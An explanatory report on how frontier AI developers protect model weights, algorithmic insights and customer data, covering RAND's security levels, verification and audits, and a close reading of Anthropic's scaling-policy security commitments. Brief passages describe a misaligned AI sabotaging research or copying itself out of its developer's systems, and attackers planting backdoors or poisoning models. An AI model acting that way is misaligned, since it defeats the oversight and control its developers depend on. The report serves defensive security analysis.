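# Security practices of frontier AI developers and the role of third-party verification

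## What AI developers protect, who attacks it, and what verification means

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Their security practices, which include securing networks, vetting staff, guarding data centres and watching for intruders, are meant to protect their models, research and customers' data from criminals, spies and saboteurs. Outsiders can't see most of this work, so they usually depend on the company to tell them how good it is. The alternative is third-party verification, in which a body independent of the developer checks whether a claim about security is true.

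Much of the vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024). The report drew on interviews with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

### What there is to lose

Model weights are the numbers a model learns during training. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated at the time that running a trained model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout the numbers fit into, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

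A thief who steals a model's weights can get around the developer's safeguards. Filters, usage logs and the staff who close abusive accounts all operate on the developer's side, so they have no effect when the thief runs the model on other machines. The model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is part of the weights, but further training can undo it. The same problems arise when developers publish weights on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of such releases as spreading "internationally and irreversibly", with safeguards that are "relatively easy to remove". Theft creates the same risks, and the developer may not know it has happened. Nobody can recall a stolen file, because its holder can make perfect copies and pass them on. Changing the passwords afterwards protects only the next model.

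Algorithmic insights are unpublished knowledge of how to train and run models efficiently. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the 2024 report, says that between 2012 and 2023 better methods alone halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months, close to a threefold gain each year. A rival who steals the methods gets that gain without doing the research.

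A thief who steals model weights gets a working model immediately, while a stolen insight helps the thief build better models later. The RAND follow-up gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had stolen this method before publication could have improved every model they trained from then on, but would still have needed chips, data and engineers. The value of an insight therefore depends heavily on who steals it. Insights are also much harder to secure than a terabyte file of weights, because they sit in code, documents and people's heads. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that some of the most important insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Whether their spread is bad for the world, and not just for the company that paid for them, is disputed, and Brass-Gershovich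 and colleagues decline to settle the question.

Customers entrust developers with conversations, documents, source code and credentials, which are the passwords and access keys that one piece of software uses to log in to another. A leaked conversation about an illness or a lawsuit harms the person it concerns. A stolen key lets an intruder use the service in the customer's name and read any data the key gives access to. In 2022 the criminal group Lapsus$ got into Okta, a company that manages logins for other firms, through one of Okta's suppliers, and then reached 366 of those firms through Okta. A developer whose model reads a client's email or edits its code is now in much the same position, because an intruder who breaches the developer could reach its clients too.

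Developers also need to protect control over their own running models, because an intruder who alters a model can do harm without taking anything. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most demanding level of protection, lists a model's inputs among the assets to guard, because an attacker could use them to poison the model or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger. The standard calls for confidentiality (nobody copies the asset), integrity (nobody alters it) and availability (it works when its owner needs it).

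Integrity matters more as developers hand work to their own models. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, AI systems already automate major parts of safety and oversight inside these companies, so a corrupted model might be checking other models. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a distinct form of insider threat because it might sabotage research or copy itself out of the developer's systems. Their first draft has no measures specific to this threat.

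### Who attacks, and the five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on the resources behind a single operation. It defined each security level, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker category with the same number.

| Attacker class | Behind one operation | An attacker who fits | Matching level: a system that... |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist who sends one phishing email to thousands of addresses | SL1: can likely thwart amateurs |
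| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A freelance hacker who hunts for exposed passwords and follows up the promising ones | SL2: can likely thwart most such efforts |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with legitimate access | Lapsus$, or a researcher with a grudge | SL3: can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
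| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications | The China-based group that entered the US government's personnel agency with a subcontractor's login | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The makers of Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

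RAND described types of attacker but did not grade these cases, so their placements are approximate. Stuxnet still illustrates the top class. It used at least four zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them, and according to press reports the operation set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant with a USB stick.

RAND defines an SL4 system as one that "can likely" stop most operations of its class, and an SL5 system as one that somebody "could plausibly" claim does so. It does not give a probability for "likely", which matters because the strongest states can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. If a defence has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each operation and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

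Insiders first appear at OC3. An insider may have little money and modest hacking skill, but starts with access that an outside gang would spend months trying to get. RAND judged that defending against an insider takes about as much investment as defending against such a gang. SL2 covers attackers only up to OC2, so a developer at SL2 has not claimed to be secure against its own staff.

A company can have different security levels for different assets, so a claim to be at SL3 is incomplete unless it specifies what is at that level. The 2024 report covered only the theft of weights, not sabotage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a separate scale for insights, based on the same five attackers, and note that a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights.

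The scale is nonetheless widely used. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) still used the five tiers as a reference point in August 2026. Developers cite the levels in their own safety policies, sometimes loosely. One policy reviewed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) offers security "generally aligned with" a RAND level. According to a footnote, the developer means RAND's goals and principles but not the specific measures RAND listed to meet them.

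### How they get in

RAND counted 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, and found that the vast majority had already worked against real organisations. Many need no great technical skill. Five of them, in everyday terms:

- Talking an employee into handing over a password. Lapsus$, some of whose members were teenagers, reached sensitive information at Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung with this and similar tricks.
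- Finding a password that somebody left lying about. Toyota and Microsoft both suffered breaches after credentials ended up in public code repositories.
- Walking in. Thieves posing as overnight janitors put keystroke recorders on computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London.
- Picking up a forgotten copy. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street, with details of security patrols and camera positions on it.
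- Coming in through a supplier. The thieves who took customers' financial data from the American retailer Target first broke into its heating and ventilation contractor.

These are separate ways to steal the weights, so strong defenses against one do not make up for weak defenses against another. Excellent encryption does not help if a researcher left a spare copy of the weights on an old test server. The list for insights grows to 44, with additions that include coaxing an employee into talking, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and learning what former staff remember. Neither list is complete, and RAND assumed that states have methods outside experts have not yet discovered.

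### What it means to check a claim

Suppose a developer announces that only 20 people can access the weights of its best model. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to "the low tens" of people, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

*Conformity Assessment Basics*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes three parties that can do the checking. The first party is the supplier. For example, the developer's own security team counts the names on its access list and reports 20. The second party is the purchaser or user, such as a bank that demands to see the access policy before it signs a contract for the service. The third party is an independent body with no interest in the deal, which itself retrieves the list from the developer's systems. NIST gives government a separate role where regulation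 is involved.

The first two checks and an ordinary outside critic have opposite weaknesses. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a company's statements may rest on excellent access but lack credibility, because the company has a stake in the answer, while outsiders without that conflict often cannot see enough to judge. One remedy is for the developer to show the list of 20 names in confidence to an independent checker, who then publishes a conclusion. This is better than publishing everything, because a public list would help anyone planning a bribe. But if the developer decides which of the checker's reports the public sees, the result is still vendor assurance, the general term for security statements that a developer makes or controls.

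Checkers can also do different kinds of work, and Brundage and colleagues use separate terms for them. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true. To verify that only 20 people can access the weights, a verifier would first have to establish whether the claim covers administrators who could grant themselves access, staff with emergency "break-glass" permissions, the cloud company's engineers, and automated accounts that a much larger team can instruct. The verifier would then take the permission list from the live system, compare it with several months of access logs, and interview the people who approve requests. The hardest part is confirming that no copy of the weights has been missed. An accurate list of 20 for the main storage system doesn't show who can access a backup or a leftover training file elsewhere, and to rule those out the verifier needs to know every place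 where the weights have been.

Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Here, the evaluator tests how well the restriction works. Testers might pose as an unauthorised employee trying to get in, or as one of the authorised 20 trying to carry the file out, and record how far they get before anyone notices. The result can be poor even if the claim is true. Twenty people who can each copy the whole file to a laptop may pose a greater risk than 200 who work through an interface that never releases it. RAND recommended such interfaces as a way to ease the dispute over how many people should have access.

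An audit is broader than either. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both. An auditor would verify the 20, test the barrier, and compare the arrangement with a standard or the developer's own published policy. The auditor would also check how names join and leave the list, who can make exceptions, and whether the figure was still 20 during the rush before the last product launch. The findings deserve more or less confidence depending on the auditor's access and effort, which Brundage and colleagues grade on a scale of AI Assurance Levels.

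An audit may be "carried out internally or by an independent third party", according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The frontier AI audits that Brundage and colleagues propose are always done by independent third parties with deep access to non-public information.

### Two different questions

Customers who ask whether an AI company is secure tend to mean whether their data is safe with it. The likely dangers are criminals, careless staff and misconfigured software, and customers who dislike the answer can negotiate better terms or go elsewhere. The public's question is whether a state could steal the model, which concerns attackers at OC4 and OC5. The people a stolen model might harm have no contract with the developer and may never have used its products.

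Evidence that a developer protects its model weights may be useless for judging whether it protects customer data, and vice versa. Proof that only 20 people can reach the weights doesn't show a hospital how many support staff can read its patients' conversations. A developer could keep its weights on an isolated network behind armed guards and still lose its customers' chat logs through a billing contractor. Similarly, a careful review of how the company encrypts and deletes customer records may not cover the servers that hold the weights, or an attacker with a thousand people and a billion dollars.

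## Setting the level of security to require

Judging whether a developer's security is "adequate" requires first choosing a level for it to meet. RAND's scale links sets of measures to the attackers they would probably stop, but leaves open which level to require. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, argues that nuclear facilities have hazard categories with matching safeguards, while AI has no agreed way to tell when a model becomes dangerous and no agreed protections for models that do. The proposal would have federal agencies publish such a scale within six months. Until one exists, whoever assesses a developer has to work out which level to require.

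### From what a model can do to the level it needs

Setting the level of security starts with identifying the most dangerous or valuable thing the model can do that a thief couldn't get elsewhere. The next step is to ask who would want that ability and how much the most capable of them would spend to get it. The answer determines the attacker class, which determines the level of security to require. The cases below are invented and use RAND's attacker classes.

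| What the model can do | Who would go to the most trouble for it | Level that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond what a freely downloadable model can do | Opportunists looking for something to sell | SL2 |
| Guide a small group through making a biological weapon | A well-funded terrorist group, or an insider who sympathises with one | SL3 |
| Find zero-days faster than human experts | Intelligence services, as part of their routine work | SL4 |
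| Do most AI research without people | The strongest states, as a top priority | SL5 |

The same states appear in the last two rows, so the choice between SL4 and SL5 depends on whether the model would be among the few things a leading state wants most. Thiergart and colleagues think a model would meet that condition once its developer comes close to fully automating its own AI research, because a rival state would have reason to steal or sabotage a model that builds better models.

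The security level in the second row may be too low. An intelligence service could steal the bioweapons model and then lose control of it, as the US National Security Agency did with one of its own hacking tools. A cautious regulator might therefore ask for SL4 even though the people most likely to misuse the model are much weaker than a state.

Some developers have set the level lower than this reasoning suggests. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, pointed out that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations one class above the attackers that SL2 is meant to stop.

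For unreleased weights, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends the NIST Cybersecurity Framework or an approximate equivalent, such as the high-impact baseline in NIST's catalogue of controls. The framework lets each organisation define its own requirements. RAND considers this reasonable when a company mainly risks its own money, but a problem when a breach would harm the wider public, because two companies can follow the same framework and end up with very different protection.

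### RAND's measures at SL3, SL4 and SL5

RAND gives a benchmark for each level, meaning the estimated minimum that a system at that level would have in place. Each level includes everything below it. RAND offers the benchmarks for calibration and says they are not a complete standard. These are the main additions:

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | A few centrally managed stores on dedicated machines | Physically separate installations with tightly defined connections | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that cannot output the weights |
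| Data leaving | Only through interfaces that make copying hard | Hardware cap on all output, for example 5 per cent of the weights' size a year | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, after review by several people |
| People | Two approvals for sensitive code; screening every six months for staff with access | A 24-hour wait on changes to the code that reaches the weights | Nobody works with the system alone; armed guards |
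| Hardware | Suppliers with a sound security record | Confidential computing; audited hardware | Mathematical proof that key components work correctly |
| Testing | An elite outside team with the code, the design and staff credentials | A team with experience of foreign intelligence services; repeated attempts to get the weights out | A dedicated team hunting for new zero-days |
| Security staff | At least two dozen, or 5 per cent of headcount if that is more | About 100 | No separate figure |
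| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Centralising the copies of the weights comes first because guards, logs and caps protect only the copies they apply to. At SL2 a researcher may still copy the weights to another server, and nobody has to track the copy, but it must meet the same security requirements as every other copy. At SL3 the researcher can't copy the weights or open the file. Staff instead use reviewed functions, such as one that takes in text and returns text. These functions are hard to design well. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight by its position, which would let anyone who ran it enough times copy the whole model. RAND would let at most 20 people make copies, and at most 50 work directly with the weights on an isolated network. Many popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings don't meet the SL3 requirements,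 because they need the full weights.

Two-person approval blocks a sensitive action until a second authorised person agrees. In a stronger version, each of two people holds part of a cryptographic key, and neither part works alone. Two-person approval stops a lone insider or a thief with one stolen account. It fails if the software has an override button or if the thief controls two accounts. SL4's 24-hour wait is meant to address the second case, since an intruder who proposes and approves a change overnight must still leave it visible for a day.

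An isolated network has no outside connection, so a remote attacker needs a person or device to carry data across, as when the makers of Stuxnet used a USB stick. Researchers can run any code inside the network, which makes isolation the most flexible option RAND permits at SL3, but it is expensive. The developer has to keep phones and storage devices out of the room and disable ports and wireless parts. A model that serves the public can't be completely isolated, so for those models RAND proposed a sealed hardware module that answers queries but cannot output the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field most needed, and a tamper-proof weight module was still among the ten most important items, as was confidential computing.

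Confidential computing protects model weights while they are in use, which ordinary encryption does not. A chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, and anyone who controls the machine can then read its memory. With confidential computing, a sealed part of the chip creates the key, decrypts the weights and runs the model, so the rest of the machine cannot read them. RAND says the key must never leave the sealed area, which must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response. The area must also withstand physical attack, which the commercial versions RAND looked at did not. Thiergart and colleagues found the same gap in 2026, noting that the threat models for commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks. They also warn that an attacker could leak the data by chaining together permitted operations that are each harmless alone.

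The last row of the table gives the number of layers of defence that would each hold if all the others failed. Suppose an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting through any one layer. If the layers fail independently, the chance of getting through two is 9 per cent, through four 0.8 per cent, and through eight less than 0.01 per cent. These figures do not hold if several layers share a flaw, so eight products from one supplier may protect no better than a single layer.

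### The limit on outgoing bandwidth

Take a hypothetical model whose weights fill 2 terabytes, in a building whose only outgoing link carries 10 megabits per second:

- File size: 2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits
- At 10 megabits per second: 1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁷ = 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days
- At 10 gigabits per second: 1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

The cap gives the security team more than two weeks to notice the theft. If the cap is built into the hardware, an intruder who controls every computer in the building still can't send data faster.

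A thief may not need the whole file, though. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each weight is cut to 4 bits. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, stealing the reduced copy would take 4.6 days. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", and a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous. Stealing a quarter of the reduced copy would take about 28 hours. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the file.

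Ten megabits per second is also a loose cap. Over a year it would let out about 39 terabytes, or nearly 20 full copies. RAND's example for SL4, 5 per cent of the weights' size a year, is about 25 kilobits per second here. At that rate, the 4-bit copy would take five years to leave. The same rate carries roughly 500 words a second, which is enough for a research team but far too little for a popular chatbot. This may explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some called them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Thiergart and colleagues adopt a hardware cap but do not specify the limit.

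The cap doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, and it doesn't protect a second copy stored elsewhere. It doesn't stop distillation, in which a rival trains an imitation on the model's answers, because those answers leave legitimately. It doesn't prevent sabotage either, because the attacker is sending data in. RAND concedes that the whole approach may stop working if small models become dangerous.

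### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that brings together security staff from AI developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. The task force aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and to let a developer activate it within six months of deciding to.

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. An overlay keeps the catalogue's text and adds guidance or fills in blanks. For example, under the catalogue's control on exfiltration, an organisation must prevent information from leaving and test whether it can get out. The overlay adds that, for the most sensitive models, the organisation must prevent this with a physical limit on bandwidth. Organisations that already use the catalogue can see exactly what SL5 would change.

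Version 0.1 covers 43 controls, chosen because they take years to put in place. Later versions will take most of the other controls that SL5 needs from existing government baselines, so a developer that met all 43 would still not be at SL5.

The design is an isolated network with smaller "weight enclaves" inside it. Only systems that need the weights run in an enclave, and they run only code that has passed testing and is cryptographically signed. Each enclave occupies a single site. Data too large for the enclave's capped link has to travel on encrypted physical media, which, according to the draft, might rule out training one model across several sites.

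The buildings follow US intelligence rules for rooms that hold classified material, with unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, almost no windows, and shielding against radio leakage, which is easiest to build in from the start. The deadline for chips is even firmer, because the manufacturer must put security features into the design before production begins, and a customer who asks afterwards has to wait for a later generation. Staffing also takes time, because a company has to recruit and vet enough people for the secure areas to keep a data centre running. The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, and only people cleared to the highest may enter those areas without an escort, always in pairs. Private vetting may not be enough against a determined state. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question that may require new legal powers.

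Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or a site security manager certifies the building. The draft raises the question of whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance but does not answer it. Its credited contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. Their help makes the controls more practical, but it also means that the companies under scrutiny helped write them.

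### Why algorithmic insights are harder to confine

A five-page description of a new training method takes up about 15 kilobytes. The hypothetical 10-megabit link could transmit it in about a hundredth of a second, and a researcher could remember it. Many people also need to know an insight to do their jobs, and outsiders can detect some insights from a model's behaviour or speed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

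Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that no one person or system holds all of it. At level 2 of their scale, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments, labelled documents and software that monitors what passes between compartments. At level 4, cryptography separates the compartments, so a planted employee can reach only one area of research. At level 5, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments, and the measures include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

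AI research often depends on combining ideas from different areas, so keeping information within separate teams hinders the work more than restricting access to a file would. The company's own AI tools can also get around these barriers, since a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may reveal one team's secret to a member of another. Experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered soundproof and shielded rooms essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

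Whether to pay for such measures depends partly on how long an insight will stay valuable. If competitors are likely to find it independently within weeks, level 4 protection makes little sense. The insight levels also apply only if the weights are suitably protected, since stolen weights can reveal how a developer made them.

### The dispute over the right level

Those who want to require SL4 or SL5 now argue mostly that these levels take a long time to reach. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be one or two years from building its next generation autonomously. A developer that waits for such a model before ordering secure chips and buildings will hold it for years in places that a state can break into. Outside reviews put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3, according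 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), so both would need large improvements to reach SL4 or SL5.

Sceptics can reply that SL5 is not yet achievable. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could meet it, so a rule requiring it immediately would amount to a ban on the models it covers. RAND's experts also disagreed about what the top levels need. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the second group is right, SL5 would add little protection. No one has built an SL5 system to test, so both views are forecasts. This uncertainty is a reason to prepare for SL5 before making it compulsory, as both the Task Force and IFP recommend. An outsider can also check preparation fairly easily, by asking whether the developer has a site,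 a chip supplier committed to the right features, and a vetting programme.

The objection that high security would slow research is well founded. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, where researchers study how models work internally, so some of the slowed work would be safety research. A careful developer that slows down might also lose its lead to a careless one. Defenders of strict security answer that the restrictions need to cover only the most dangerous models. In the draft, researchers can prototype freely elsewhere on the isolated network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts who stressed the need for strong protection and experts who stressed its drawbacks did not generally dispute each other's point. They disagreed about whether a given asset justified the drawbacks. A security level for each asset is therefore much easier to defend than a single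 level for a whole company.

A company might accept all this and still say it can't act alone. IFP argues that a developer bears only a fraction of the harm from a breach, and falls behind if it spends heavily on security while its rivals don't. Gekker and colleagues agree that threats from states exceed what any one company can handle, and want public investment in measures that companies can't justify commercially. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclose that it could profit from their recommendations.

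IFP's answer is a national effort towards SL5 over two to three years, led by the White House. The US government would fund research into secure hardware and software, help screen staff, and have its own hackers attack important AI systems every quarter. It would also build secure data centres, beginning with small pilots that run finished models but don't train new ones. The government would own the full-scale sites, which would cost tens of billions of dollars, and run them through public-private partnerships. The proposal comes from the team behind RAND's scale, so it is not independent support for that scale. It answers the objection, which concerns who should pay and whether rivals face the same rule. The model needs the same protection whoever pays for it, and the objection does not excuse a developer from central storage, two-person approval and restricted interfaces, which are SL3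 measures that a large company can adopt without the state.

The remaining objection is that theft gains little when open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only a few months behind the best closed ones. A thief would get a dangerous ability only a few months before it became public. On this view, protecting that lead does not justify slowing a developer's research for years.

But a lead of a few months may be worth a lot if the stolen model can speed up AI research, because the thief's gains start compounding immediately. A spy who stays inside the network can also take each new model as it appears and never fall behind. The lead should be measured from the developer's best internal model, which may be well ahead of anything on sale. Open-weight models also don't reduce what an attacker gains by planting a backdoor in a system that governments and companies rely on.

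Where an open-weight model actually matches a closed one in the ability that caused concern, the objection holds for theft. RAND itself sees no value in securing copies of a model that anyone can download. A regulator could then lower the level of security required to keep the older closed model's weights secret, and shift resources to protecting its successor.

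## Reading a developer's own security statements

An assessor who has chosen a required level can start by reading what the developer has published about its defences. These documents are free to read, and although they are all vendor assurance, companies reveal a lot in them, mostly in definitions and footnotes.

### Seven questions

Suppose a developer announces: "We protect our frontier models against sophisticated attackers with strict access controls." Nobody could catch the company out on this invented sentence, because almost no fact would contradict it. Seven questions bring out what it leaves open:

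- Which asset does it cover? "Frontier models" might mean the weights of the newest public model and nothing else, which leaves out internal models, algorithmic insights and customers' data.
- Which attacker? A criminal gang and an intelligence service are both sophisticated, but RAND puts them at least one class apart.
- Who falls outside the promise? Exclusions tend to sit in a footnote, or in the way the company defines a word.
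- What share of systems and staff does it reach? A control on 95 per cent of servers leaves a thief the other 5 per cent.
- On what date was it true? A company that keeps adding servers and staff can outgrow an accurate statement within months.
- Whose evidence supports it? The security team's own tests deserve less trust than a report from outsiders who tried to break in.
- What happens if it turns out to be false? If the answer is "nothing", the company risked little by saying it.

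A missing answer doesn't prove a weakness. It gives the assessor something specific to ask the company or, later, an auditor.

Anthropic is a good developer to practise reading security statements on, because readers can trace how its wording has changed. It issued nine versions of its main safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026 and logs the changes publicly.

### Who counts as a sophisticated insider

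The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. It groups protections into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic applies level 3, or ASL-3, to its stronger models, and this level includes protections against the theft of model weights.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required ASL-3 security to stop theft by attackers including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and states using broad, untargeted techniques. It did not require protection against states that target Anthropic specifically, or against about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop zero-day attacks.

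In a footnote, Anthropic then withdrew much of its promise about employees. Until 14 May 2025, it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable staff whom a government had recruited or coerced. Version 2.2 excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor revision in its public version log.

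In the footnote, Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill: anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. A basic insider has neither. ASL-3 therefore had to stop a receptionist from stealing the weights, but not a researcher who can ask for access to them. RAND's SL3 does cover such insiders, so despite the similar names, a developer can meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3.

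Anthropic explained the change in its changelog. For weapons, it feared that many people would use a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards on almost any request, was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. For models that automate junior research work, it worried mainly about sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require theft.

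The weapons argument is incomplete because if one employee copied the weights and posted them online, everyone would permanently have access to an unguarded model, whereas a developer can patch a jailbreak. Anthropic may be right that jailbreaks are more likely, but the changelog contains no estimate of how likely either is.

Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month it first applied it, to the model Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published that month, describes this first use. The company may have been correcting an overambitious promise, or it may have seen that it was about to break one. The published record fits both explanations. Internal records of who could access the weights in early May 2025 would help decide between them.

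In version 2.2, Anthropic excluded the strongest attackers because it expected the model to add little to the harm they could do. Nine months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, admitted that stopping sophisticated insiders and states with novel zero-day attacks would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". The reason for the exclusions had shifted from the protection being unnecessary to Anthropic not having it, a change that readers would notice only by comparing the two documents.

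The word "insider" caused a second dispute. Anthropic's models also run on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that model weights can be no more secure than the companies that host them. It says that Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams but probably can't stop such a team at a company that hosts its weights.

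Whether that breaks Anthropic's promise depends on the meaning of "insider", which Anthropic never defined. It explained "basic" and "sophisticated" insiders, but not whether an insider has to work for Anthropic. If a cloud provider's technicians count, the exclusion covers them and Anthropic kept its word. If only Anthropic's staff count, which is how the phrase "internal employees" reads, Anthropic promised to withstand espionage by its cloud providers. The post infers the weakness from where the weights are and does not report a theft. It still identifies an ambiguity in the wording, which a regulator could resolve by asking Anthropic which reading it intends.

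### From requirements to recommendations

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to put equivalent temporary measures in place if it could not show that it met ASL-3 for a model that needed it. Failing that, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company had met the standard, then informed the board.

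In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this structure with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in force since 8 July. The thresholds changed between versions, so the rows below match only roughly.

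| What the model can do | Security required in version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in version 3.4 | Its recommendation to the industry in version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help expert teams make new ones | ASL-4 expected, not yet defined | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider range of uses | Roughly SL4 |
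| Dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4, against theft by states | Ambitious security research; central logs of all critical AI development, which AI searches for threats | Roughly SL4, plus controls that bind even the chief executive |

Anthropic's policy recommends SL4 for the industry, which a reader searching for the term could mistake for a commitment by the company. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following [the industry-wide measures] unilaterally". For a model that transforms AI research, it plans to look for methods of stopping the best-resourced attackers, but it does not promise to find such methods by the time the model exists.

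Anthropic's reason is that a careful company that pauses loses ground to careless ones, and with it the ability to do safety research. This argument is better suited to pauses than to security, because a developer that secures its weights keeps them from thieves whatever its competitors do, and many of the measures don't require it to stop training. Anthropic could answer that a thief who fails to steal its model will steal an equally capable one from a rival, so it would bear the whole cost of SL4 for little public benefit. This holds only while a rival has such a model and weaker defences.

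Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay, both for models that cross the threshold for automated research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match them before going on. Anthropic decides whether either condition holds, and expects that it often won't have enough information to tell.

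Anthropic now publishes its security goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and they include preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models. It publicly grades itself against these goals, which it says are not hard commitments. It also says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it.

Two early results show how to read such grades. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had achieved its goal of launching "moonshot" security research projects, and replaced it with more detailed goals. A company can meet such a goal by starting the projects, even if they never make its model weights harder to steal. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that the company completed "world-class" internal testing of its safeguards on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. That goal concerned the misuse of models rather than their theft, and Anthropic itself judged whether the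 testing was world-class.

Five versions appeared between February and July 2026. Most of the changes were small, but one in July affects which employees can check Anthropic's claims. The company used to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. RAND recommends this kind of compartmentalisation for secrets, and it is sensible here, but it also means that fewer people can spot a false statement.

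### The ten controls on model weights

Anthropic's most detailed public account of how it guards its model weights is a short appendix to its risk reports. In February, Anthropic listed ten "notable" controls in that appendix. The right-hand column below lists questions the descriptions leave unanswered.

| Control | Left open |
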